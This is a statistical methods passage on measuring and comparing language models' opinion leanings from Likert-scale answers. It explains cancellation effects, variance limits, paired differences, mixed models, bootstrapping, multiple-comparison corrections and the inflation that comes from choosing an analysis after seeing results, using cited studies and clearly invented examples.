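Answers can cancel across runs, paraphrases or statements. A researcher can find out where by taking absolute values at successive stages of the averaging. The models in the table are invented, and each has an overall score of 0. All except the neutral one give only "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", with many runs per paraphrase.

| Absolute value taken of | Neutral | Cancels across runs | Cancels across paraphrases | Cancels across statements |
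|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each paraphrase's average | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Each statement's average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The overall average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure falls to 0 at the stage where the answers cancel.

If a model's answers cancel out across runs of the same prompt, two users who ask the same question may get opposite answers.

When answers cancel out across paraphrases, the side the model takes depends on the wording. The model may have no stable position, but the paraphrases may also make different claims, as "ban" and "restrict" do in the facial recognition example. A model that always picks the option labeled A also gives answers that cancel out when half of the prompts reverse the scale.

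If the answers cancel across statements, the model may have a stable position on each statement, with some scored positive and others negative. Someone who supports inspections of AI laboratories but opposes licensing has a coherent view, even though the two answers cancel on a scale of support for regulation. The answers could also cancel because a statement is scored in the wrong direction, or because the model tends to agree with statements whatever their content (acquiescence) and the questionnaire has equal numbers in each direction.

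With few runs, chance makes a model's overall leaning look stronger than it is. If a model picks "strongly agree" (+2) or "strongly disagree" (−2) at random with equal probability, the mean score over five runs will be 0.75 away from zero on average. Over 50 runs, that distance falls to 0.22.

### Why a strong average limits the variance

The variance equals the average of the squared codes minus the square of the mean. On a scale from −2 to +2, no squared code can exceed 4, so:

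variance ≤ 4 − mean²

The variance reaches this limit only if every answer is at one end of the scale or the other.

| Mean | Largest possible variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| ±1 | 3.00 |
| ±1.5 | 1.75 |
| ±1.8 | 0.76 |
| ±2 | 0 |

With few runs, the exact limit on the variance can be lower. *Sidelining the mean* (Mestdagh, 2017) derives it by moving two answers apart by equal amounts, which raises the variance without changing the mean. This is possible whenever at least two answers lie between the ends of the scale, so when the variance is at its maximum, at most one answer lies there. The five answers about licensing have a mean of 0.6 and a sample variance of 1.3. The most varied five answers with that mean are +2, +2, +2, −1 and −2, which have a sample variance of 3.8.

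Because of this limit, raw variances are a poor way to compare the consistency of models with different averages. In this invented example, the positions behind two models' answers both have a standard deviation of 1. The thresholds between response options are −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5, as in the earlier cumulative probit example.

| | Average position 0 | Average position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean code | 0 | +1.62 |
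| Variance of the codes | 1.02 | 0.40 |
| Largest possible variance | 4.00 | 1.38 |
| Standard deviation / largest possible | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The model with the stronger average has less than half the variance only because many of its positions lie beyond the last threshold, where they all get the code +2. The last row corrects for most of this. Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues propose this ratio, which they call the "relative variability index", in *Sidelining the Mean* for data such as repeated ratings of a person's mood. The correction can change a conclusion. *Neuroticism may not reflect emotional variability*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies with 1,205 participants, found that the link between neuroticism and variable negative emotions disappeared when variability was measured with the index.

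The index is unreliable near the ends of the scale, where it divides by a very small number. If a model answers "strongly agree" in 99 of 100 runs and "agree" in one, the index is 1, its maximum, because no other set of 100 answers with that mean varies more. With two "agree" answers it falls to 0.70, and with none it is undefined. Mestdagh and colleagues recommend giving such cases less weight. For a model that almost always gives the same answer, the share of runs with the most common answer is easier to interpret.

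### Stronger opinions and lower consistency in the POBs survey

Kour and colleagues found that models with stronger opinions were less consistent within a topic, with a correlation of about −0.9 across ten models. The correlation calculated from their published scores is −0.88 for direct answers, −0.93 with reasoning and −0.91 after self-reflection. They see an inherent tension between strong opinions and consistency.

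Strength is the mean absolute score, and consistency is 1 minus the standard deviation of a topic's question averages. The limit on the variance makes models with strong averages look more consistent, so it cannot explain the negative correlation between strength and consistency. But strength also affects the standard deviation directly. If a model takes one side on 15 of a topic's 20 questions and the other side on five, stronger answers on both sides move the question averages further apart, which lowers the consistency score.

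| Every answer is | Strength | Topic average | Standard deviation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 ("agree" or "disagree") | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| ±1 (the "strongly" options) | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The model's answers fall on the same side of every question in both rows, but its consistency falls from 0.57 to 0.13. If models differed only in how strongly they answered, the correlation would be exactly −1, so the formulas could produce the entire correlation.

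Stronger models don't have to switch sides more often, however. A model that strongly took the same side on every question in a topic would have a strength of 1 and a consistency of 1, so whether stronger models do switch more often has to be checked in the data.

A rough check is to average how far a model's published topic averages are from zero, then divide by the model's strength. The result is about 1 if the model's answers within each topic are all on one side, and 0 if they cancel completely. The table shows two pairs of models that answered at least 91% of the time on every topic with two opposing sides.

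| Model | Strength | Average distance of topic averages from 0 | Distance / strength | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Granite 3 8B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The two Llama models are the survey's best and worst on the two measures combined, yet their answers cancel to the same degree. If the smaller model had kept each answer on the same side of neutral but answered 0.79 / 0.43 = 1.84 times as strongly, its standard deviation would have been 0.72, more than the larger model's 0.64. The difference in strength alone can therefore account for the whole difference in consistency. In the Granite pair, the newer model's answers cancel more, so some of its lower consistency may come from having more answers on opposing sides. Even there, the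 difference in strength alone would give a standard deviation of 0.65, above the observed 0.58.

This check is approximate because the strength figures cover all 20 topics, while the other columns cover only the 14 with opposing sides. With each model's average answer to each question, a researcher could resolve this by measuring strength over the same 14 topics and counting the share of questions on which each model departs from its majority side in the topic. If the stronger models depart more often, part of the finding is real. Even then, the correlation of −0.88 comes from only ten models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to −0.97 if the models are treated as independent, although several are related.

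### Thirty-one models compared with American politicians and voters

A model with one-sided views on particular topics can look moderate when its answers to different statements cancel out. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, compared 31 models with three groups in the United States. They told each model to pretend to be a member of each group and gave it the same bills, court cases or survey questions as that group.

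| Comparison group | Material | Where the models fell |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | 495 bills | between the parties on the main partisan dimension |
| Supreme Court justices | 59 cases | mostly between the liberal and conservative justices |
| Voters | 46 survey questions | mostly close to strong Democrats |

Compared with members of Congress, the models looked moderate only on the main dimension. On a second dimension, usually interpreted as civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of the Democrats.

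The researchers then split the voter survey into eight topics and found that most of the eight models took extreme liberal positions on some topics and extreme conservative positions on others. Mistral Nemo was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative on gun control and policing. GPT-4o came closest to being consistently partisan, with positions near or to the left of strong Democrats on nearly every topic. The researchers conclude that the models' overall leaning looks small because their opposing extreme views offset each other, as they do for many moderate voters.

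The topic scores support this for models such as Mistral Nemo, but less so for the whole group, since most models leaned clearly towards the Democrats on the same survey. The models could only support or oppose each proposal, so an "extreme" topic score shows that the answers were one-sided, not that they were strong. With 46 questions on eight topics, each score depends on about six answers.

The models ran at a temperature of zero and usually repeated their answers, so variation between runs does not explain the opposed positions. Acquiescence is harder to rule out, because a model that supported most proposals would look liberal on topics where most proposals were liberal and conservative on the others.

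The study measured ideological inconsistency by coding conservative answers as +1 and liberal ones as −1, then calculating the variance of each respondent's answers. Because both codes square to 1, the variance is always 1 − mean². The median variance was about 0.8 for voters, 0.37 for legislators and 0.25 for justices, which corresponds to means about 0.45, 0.79 and 0.87 from zero. The variances contain no information beyond the size of the overall leaning, so the evidence for opposed views has to come from the topic scores.

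A model's scores on individual topics can also matter more than its overall average for how it affects users. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Aldahoul and colleagues used chatbots chosen for their extreme positions on particular topics. Discussing a policy with one of these chatbots made people about 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the chatbot. A model could therefore influence users in one direction on a topic even if its overall average leans the other way.

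### Extremeness and directional agreement

*Navigating the digital spectrum* uses two measures to find out how a model reached its position on the Political Compass. Both use the model's most probable response option for each statement, averaged over the study's prompt configurations.

- **Extremeness** is the share of statements on which that option is "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".
- **Directional agreement** is the share on which it moves the score in a chosen direction. For models without a political role, the study chose libertarian-left in advance, because earlier research had found that leaning.

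Random answers would score 0.50 on both measures, since two of the four options are strong and two are on each side. Because the social axis has 12 statements in one direction and 31 in the other, a model that always agreed or always disagreed could reach 0.72. The study therefore weights the two groups equally, which brings such a model back to 0.50.

| Model and role | Extremeness, economic / social | Directional agreement, economic / social |
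|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no role | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, no role | 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 27B, centrist | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.71 |

Gemma 3 1B chose a strong option on nearly four-fifths of the statements, but it scored close to the centre of the compass because its answers cancelled out. Gemma 3 27B, when told to be a centrist, had a small average because it mostly chose mild options. The direction of its answers barely changed on the social axis and weakened somewhat on the economic one.

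A directional agreement of 0.50 doesn't prove that answers are random, because a model with firm libertarian-left views on half of the statements and firm opposite views on the other half would get the same score. The stronger evidence for Gemma 3 1B is that its score stayed at 0.50 on both axes in all six conditions, including roles from opposite corners of the compass. If the model had used the content of the statements and the role, its score would have changed between roles. The study concludes that the model's position near the centre reflects a weak response to content rather than centrism.

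The measures do not reflect how close the decision was, so a model that gives "agree" a probability of 51% counts the same as one that gives it 99%. However, changing the temperature does not affect them. If the scale had a neutral option, the researcher would also have to report the share of neutral answers, and the chance levels would change.

### What to show beside the mean

Most kinds of cancellation become visible when researchers report the mean along with the full distribution of answers, the net agreement, the mean absolute score and the spread between paraphrases. The table gives these measures for four invented models that all have a mean of 0 on one statement.

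| Distribution of answers | Net agreement | Mean absolute score | Standard deviation between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% "neutral" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% "strongly agree", 50% "strongly disagree", in every paraphrase | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "Strongly agree" in half of the paraphrases, "strongly disagree" in the rest | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 60% "agree", 10% "neutral", 30% "strongly disagree", in every paraphrase | +0.3 | 1.2 | 0 |

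The mean absolute score separates the neutral model from the others, and the spread between paraphrases shows whether a model's side depends on the wording. The last model agrees twice as often as it disagrees, which shows in its net agreement but not in its mean, because it disagrees more strongly than it agrees. If there is room for only one addition, the distribution is the best choice, because readers can calculate the mean, net agreement and mean absolute score from it, though not the spread between paraphrases.

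The last column assumes that the researcher has subtracted the variation between runs. Without this step, ten runs per paraphrase would give the model in the second row a standard deviation of about √(4/10) = 0.63, even though the wording doesn't affect its answers. The mean absolute score should exclude refusals, since scoring them as 0 makes a model that often refuses look neutral. If the researcher applies a questionnaire's scoring directions and then plots one point per statement, the chart also shows cancellation across statements.

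None of these figures explains why a model always answers "neutral". Survey researchers have the same problem with people. A 2017 European survey of more than 80,000 people found an average attitude to robots near the midpoint, and *Let’s not be indifferent about robots* points out that such an average can reflect indifference or strong positive and negative attitudes at once. A remedy is to ask about the two sides separately. For a language model, one prompt could ask how strong the reasons for a policy are, from 0 to 3, and another how strong the reasons against it are. The Griffin formula, which *An Examination of Whether Mindfulness Can Predict the Relationship* uses for people's attitudes, combines the two ratings:

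ambivalence = (for + against) / 2 − |for − against|

Two ratings of 3 give an ambivalence of 3, two ratings of 0 give 0, and a 3 with a 0 gives −1.5. A model that reports strong reasons on both sides would therefore score 3, and one that reports none would score 0, even if both models always answered "neutral" to the original statement.

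## Comparing two or more models

A gap between two models' scores is easiest to interpret when only the model differs. Each model should get the same statements, wordings, option orders and number of runs, and the researcher should collect and code the answers in the same way. If "strongly agree" is always listed first for model A but only half the time for model B, the gap may come from the option order. Unequal numbers of runs don't bias an average score, but they distort comparisons of strength and spread.

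Guidance on capability tests is less strict about prompts. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators always to score models the same way, but allows a different prompt for each model when the aim is to find out the most each can do. Signed scores don't measure best performance, so tailored prompts would only mix the effect of the wording with the effect of the model. If one model can't follow the shared answer format, the researcher can change the format for all of them.

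### The variance of a paired difference

A paired difference is A's score minus B's score on the same statement and the same wording. Much of current practice in testing language models follows Miller, who recommended analysing these differences instead of comparing two separate averages. If r is the correlation between the two averages across repetitions of the study, the variance of their difference is:

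variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B)

Suppose each model's average has a variance of 0.034, as in the earlier design with ten paraphrases and five runs of each, and the correlation is 0.6.

| Analysis | Variance of the difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing ignored | 0.034 + 0.034 = 0.068 | 0.261 |
| Paired | 0.068 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.034 = 0.0272 | 0.165 |

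Without pairing, the researcher would need 2.5 times as many paraphrases to reach the same standard error.

The gain comes from wording effects that the models share. In that design, the variance between wordings was 0.30 and the variance between runs was 0.20. A correlation of 0.6 means that 0.204 of the 0.30 comes from shared effects and the other 0.096 from effects specific to each model. Subtracting B's score from A's cancels the shared part, so the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.096/10 + 2 × 0.20/50 = 0.0272. The table illustrates this with three invented wordings.

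| Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on A − B |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

If most wordings shifted the models' scores in opposite directions, the correlation between the scores would be negative and the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one, but the paired standard error would still be the right one to report.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026, *Machine individuality*) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive a word is. On average, differences between words that all the models agreed on accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and individual models rating particular words unusually high or low accounted for 16.9%. These averages imply a correlation of about 0.66 between two models' word scores once run noise is removed. The model-specific share ranged from 4.8% for positivity to 34.0%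 for association with gender, so pairing two models' scores by item helps much more on some subjects than on others. The study didn't vary the phrasing of its prompts, so it provides little evidence about how far wording effects cancel.

Pairing doesn't remove a model's general tendency to give high ratings (acquiescence). A difference in acquiescence between models therefore looks like a difference in opinion unless positively and negatively scored items are balanced.

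Two shortcuts for comparing models can give wrong answers. The first is checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap. In the example, each interval extends 0.42 to either side of its average, so the intervals overlap until the difference between the averages exceeds 0.83, but the paired interval excludes zero at a difference of 0.37. The second is concluding that the models differ because only one of them differs significantly from neutral. If A averaged +0.45 and B averaged +0.35, only A would differ significantly from neutral, but the difference between them would be just 0.10, with a standard error of 0.165.

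### Grouping the differences by statement

For a questionnaire, the simplest sound analysis has four steps:

1. Average the runs for each model, statement and wording.
2. Subtract B's average from A's for each statement and wording.
3. Average these differences over the wordings, which leaves one difference per statement.
4. Average over the statements, and divide the standard deviation of the statement differences by the square root of the number of statements to get the standard error.

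Step 3 matters because the paraphrases of one statement are not independent observations. Twenty statements with ten paraphrases each give 20 observations, not 200, for a claim about statements in general. Miller's formula for grouped questions accounts for this dependence, and gives almost the same result as these steps when every statement has the same number of paraphrases. On a test of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, Miller found that grouping the translations of each question raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

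The method assumes many independently drawn statements. Miller's calculations suggest that a new test needs about 1,000 questions, far more than most opinion questionnaires contain. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, but with fewer statements it has to extend further, to 2.09 for 20 statements and 2.36 for eight.

Grouping by statement also misses the effect of instruction wordings that all statements share. If one instruction raises A's scores on every statement but doesn't change B's, the differences between the models all shift together, so the spread between statements doesn't show the effect. A quick check is to average the differences over statements for each instruction and see how much these averages vary.

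### Resampling statements and wordings

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the original. Each draw should mimic how a new study would sample its data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

To compare two models on 20 statements, the researcher draws 20 statements at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw keeps both models' scores for every statement drawn and averages the differences between them. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval. If all the statements share a set of instruction wordings, each draw must also resample those wordings and use the same selection for every statement. Resampling single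 runs would capture only the randomness in the models' output.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Shared wordings complicate the sampling scheme, and a break-even ratio between two codings is a complicated statistic.

The bootstrap assumes that the sample resembles the pool it came from, which is doubtful with very few wordings. With three wordings, one draw in nine repeats a single wording three times, and the standard error for the wordings is about 18% too small. With ten, it is about 5% too small.

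### Mixed models

A mixed model is a regression that estimates the variance components and the difference between the language models together:

score = overall mean + model + statement + wording + model × statement + model × wording + statement × wording + noise

Here "model × wording" is the extra effect a wording has on one language model. Like Messing, the researcher treats the language models as fixed and the statements and wordings as random draws. Subtracting B's score from A's cancels the statement, wording and statement × wording terms and leaves the noise and the two terms that involve the model.

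As an invented example, suppose the model × statement variance is 0.10 and the model × wording variance is 0.02, with five shared wordings and negligible noise. With 20 statements, the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.10/20 + 2 × 0.02/5 = 0.018, which gives a standard error of 0.13. With 200 statements, the standard error is still 0.09, because adding statements doesn't reduce the variance from the wordings.

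Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, shows how much this can matter. The data covered 17 models under six harnesses (the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools), and Messing treated each harness as a prompt variant. The effects specific to one model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The leaderboard's intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's separated none. Harnesses explain only part of that change, because the published intervals also ignored the choice of tasks and counted only reruns of the same 89.

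Official guidance also recommends mixed models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's online summary, *New Report*, some pairs of language models differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population, and mixed models gave narrower intervals for the wider population but required more assumptions. For signed scores, NIST's distinction corresponds to the earlier one between a questionnaire's own statements and a wider pool of statements.

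A mixed model has little data for estimating the variance between wordings when there are only a few of them. The software often estimates this variance as exactly zero, and the standard error then leaves it out. With five or fewer wordings, it is safer to treat them as fixed effects and limit the conclusion to those wordings.

An ordinal mixed model does the same with the response options instead of their codes, by adding effects for statements and wordings to a cumulative probit or logit model. Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, recommend this approach and call Miller's method "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". They compared three language models on 25 programming questions with three runs each, scoring the answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct. The odds of a higher score were 1.73 times as large for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT-4.1, with a 95%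 interval from 0.92 to 3.26. A Bayesian version gave a 92.1% probability that Claude was better.

Their regression includes an effect for each question but none for each combination of language model and question. If Claude happens to be good at one question, its three runs count as three separate pieces of evidence that it is better in general, so the interval may be too narrow. A study of signed scores should include the model × statement term, and the model × wording term if there are enough wordings. Like any cumulative probit model used to compare language models, the ordinal version also makes the doubtful assumption that they share the same thresholds.

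### Fourteen languages and eleven wordings

Gurgurov and colleagues tested for differences between languages within each model, but the same reasoning applies to differences between models. For each of seven models, they had 11 Political Compass positions per language, one for each instruction wording. In an overall test, positions differed between the 14 languages for every model on both axes. They then compared all 91 pairs of languages using the Mann–Whitney test with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

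| Model | Significant pairs, social axis | Significant pairs, economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 49 | 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 43 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31 | 25 |
| Aya 8B | 28 | 36 |
| Aya 32B | 53 | 44 |

Many of the corrected p-values are close to 0.007. When all 11 scores in one language are higher than all 11 in the other, the usual approximation to this test gives a p-value of about 0.00008, which becomes 0.0074 after the correction multiplies it by 91. So for many pairs, no choice among the 11 wordings would have reversed the order of the two languages, which is good evidence that the instruction wording doesn't explain those gaps.

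Syiem and Velloso point out that the Mann–Whitney test is for independent groups, but these groups are paired because each language uses translations of the same 11 wordings. Ignoring the pairing can hide a consistent difference. Suppose the scores in one language run from −3.0 to −1.0 in steps of 0.2, and the score in another language is 0.3 higher under every wording. The second language is further right under all 11, but the Mann–Whitney test gives a p-value of 0.32 even before correction. How much this matters for the study depends on how similarly a wording and its translations shift the scores, which the researchers could check by correlating the scores across languages.

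Switching to a paired rank test would not have solved the problem. With 11 wordings, the smallest p-value the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give is 2/2¹¹ = 0.00098, which becomes 0.089 after multiplying by 91. No pair of languages could have reached significance at 0.05, however consistent the difference. A twelfth wording would have lowered the corrected minimum to 0.044. A paired t-test has no such minimum, but with only 11 differences it depends more on the shape of their distribution.

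The results generalise to similar instructions if the 11 wordings are a fair sample of them, but not to other political statements. Every score comes from the same 62 statements, and the test doesn't account for differences between them. A few statements with slanted translations could produce a difference between two languages under all 11 wordings. To support a broader claim, the researchers would have to calculate the difference between the two languages for each statement and base the test on the spread of those differences.

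The study found more significant language pairs in larger models, and suggests that these models have more finely differentiated ideological representations of the languages. But a pair can also become significant because its scores vary less across paraphrases, even if the gap between the two languages stays the same. The sizes of the gaps would therefore be better evidence than the number of significant pairs.

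A researcher could compare the seven models in one language by using a paired test on the same 11 wordings. With 21 pairs of models, the smallest possible corrected p-value from the signed-rank test would be 0.02, low enough to detect a consistent difference. The study's claim that larger models lean further towards the libertarian left rests on plots of their positions. A direct test would subtract the smaller model's score from the larger one's on each statement and group the differences by statement.

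### Many tests

If two models did not differ at all, testing them on each of 62 statements at the 5% level would still produce about three significant differences by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 96%. The number of tests also grows with the number of models compared, since ten models make 45 pairs.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but with 62 tests it requires a p-value below 0.0008. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/62, and treats that difference and all those ranked before it as significant. This limits the expected share of false positives among the significant differences to 5%, which suits a search for statements to examine further.

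The researcher also has to decide which tests to correct for together. Gurgurov and colleagues' p-values are consistent with a correction for the 91 pairs within one model and axis, but the study has 14 such sets, or 1,274 tests. Multiplying by 1,274 instead would raise the p-value for complete separation from 0.0074 to 0.10, so none of those pairs would be significant. With an exact calculation of the same test instead of the approximation, the p-value after this larger correction would be 0.004. The approximation matters more with this many tests because the correction depends on very small p-values.

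A single comparison named in advance, such as the average difference over the whole questionnaire, needs no correction for multiple comparisons. When models are compared on many statements, the largest difference will usually shrink if the test is repeated, because chance helped make it the largest. Rerunning the statements that showed the largest differences with new paraphrases gives a fairer estimate.

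### Detectable gaps and large gaps

With enough statements and wordings, almost any difference between two models becomes statistically significant. The researcher should therefore decide separately, before seeing the results, how large a difference must be to matter. On a scale from −2 to +2, a gap of 0.25 would result if one model gave the same answers as the other, except that a quarter of them were one option higher. The table uses 0.25 as the smallest gap that matters, and its confidence intervals are invented.

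| 95% interval for A − B | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +0.02 to +0.10 | A scores higher, but the gap is too small to matter |
| −0.12 to +0.15 | any gap is too small to matter |
| −0.30 to +0.90 | the study cannot tell |
| +0.35 to +0.75 | A scores higher, and the gap matters |

A study that reported only p-values would label both of the middle two rows "not significant". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets such bounds in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model as if they came from different models. A method that often finds a difference between those samples is unreliable.

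Miller's formula for the size of a study can show beforehand whether a gap is detectable. For an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% level:

number of statements = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the statement differences / gap)²

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, detecting a gap of 0.25 requires 46 statements, and detecting a gap of 0.10 requires 283. With 20 statements, the smallest gap a researcher could expect to detect is about 0.38.

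More runs help only if noise between runs accounts for a large part of the variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that it usually does on tests with correct answers. On one mathematics test, the standard error from randomness in the answers was typically more than twice that from the choice of questions. More runs help less when models repeat the same opinion in nearly every run.

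### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

Five codings, ten wordings and two ways of treating refusals give 100 possible comparisons of the same two models. A researcher who tries several and reports the clearest one will overstate the gap, even without intending to mislead. Messing calculates this inflation for leaderboards by multiplying the standard deviation of a single result by the expected maximum of several random draws, which is 1.54 for ten draws from a standard normal distribution.

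In the example with a standard error of 0.165, the difference between the models under a single wording has a standard deviation of 0.52. Even if the models had the same average over the pool of wordings, the wording most favourable to A out of ten would put A ahead by 1.54 × 0.52 = 0.80 on average.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions when researchers use models to annotate texts. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one supported by the reference labels, which came mostly from human annotators.

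The error rate was about 31% for the most capable models in the study and 50% for small ones. This figure averages the error rate for hypotheses where the reference labels showed no difference and the rate for those where they showed one. Errors were most common near the threshold of significance, where the rate approached 70%. A researcher who deliberately searched the tested models and prompts could have found a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a difference, and a significant effect in the wrong direction for 68.3% of those with one.

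These percentages come from annotation tasks and do not estimate how often comparisons of signed scores go wrong. A model's own Likert answer has no reference label, so it cannot be wrong in the way an annotation can. The choice of model was also one of the things researchers could vary in the study, whereas a comparison of models is meant to measure the differences between them. But researchers have the same freedom over prompts and coding in both cases. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the configuration in advance and reporting every combination tried, which works for both.

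### A comparison from start to finish

In this invented study, a researcher wants to know whether model A's answers support AI regulation more than model B's. Before collecting any answers, the researcher chooses the average difference as the main result, codes the answers from −2 to +2, and sets 0.25 as the smallest gap that matters. The researcher also plans a second analysis with the codes −1, 0 and +1. Agreement counts as support for regulation on four of the eight statements and as opposition on the other four. Each statement has six prompt versions, which combine a paraphrase of the statement with one of six shared instructions, and half of the versions reverse the order of the options. Running each version five times takes 240 calls per model. Neither model refuses to answer, so refusals cannot affect the comparison.

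The table shows the scores after reversing the negatively scored statements.

| Statement | A | B | A − B | A − B with codes −1, 0, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 2 | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 3 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 4 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 6 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 7 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 8 | +1.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
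| **Average** | **+0.75** | **+0.35** | **+0.40** | **+0.10** |

The eight differences have a standard deviation of 0.28, so the standard error of their mean is 0.28/√8 = 0.10. The 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors to each side of the mean, from +0.17 to +0.63. Treating the two columns of scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.24 and an interval that includes zero.

Next, the researcher averages the differences over statements for each of the six prompt versions, and gets 0.46, 0.31, 0.52, 0.35, 0.43 and 0.33. A is ahead in every version. The spread across the six versions gives a standard error of 0.03 and a 95% interval from +0.31 to +0.49. The whole interval is above 0.25, so for these eight statements and similar prompts, the gap is large enough to matter. For similar statements in general, the interval is +0.17 to +0.63, so A scores higher, but the gap may or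 may not reach 0.25. Adding the variance from the shared instructions would widen this second interval only slightly.

With the codes −1, 0 and +1, the average difference falls to +0.10 (standard error 0.06, interval −0.03 to +0.23). The other 0.30 of the original gap is the difference in strong balance, so most of the gap comes from how strongly the models answer. Because both parts are positive, A's average is higher under every symmetric coding, but the evidence that A sides with regulation more often is weak.

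The researcher can therefore report that A scored 0.40 higher than B, mainly because A expressed its support more strongly or B expressed its opposition more strongly. The researcher can also report that the study did not establish whether A supports regulation more often than B does.
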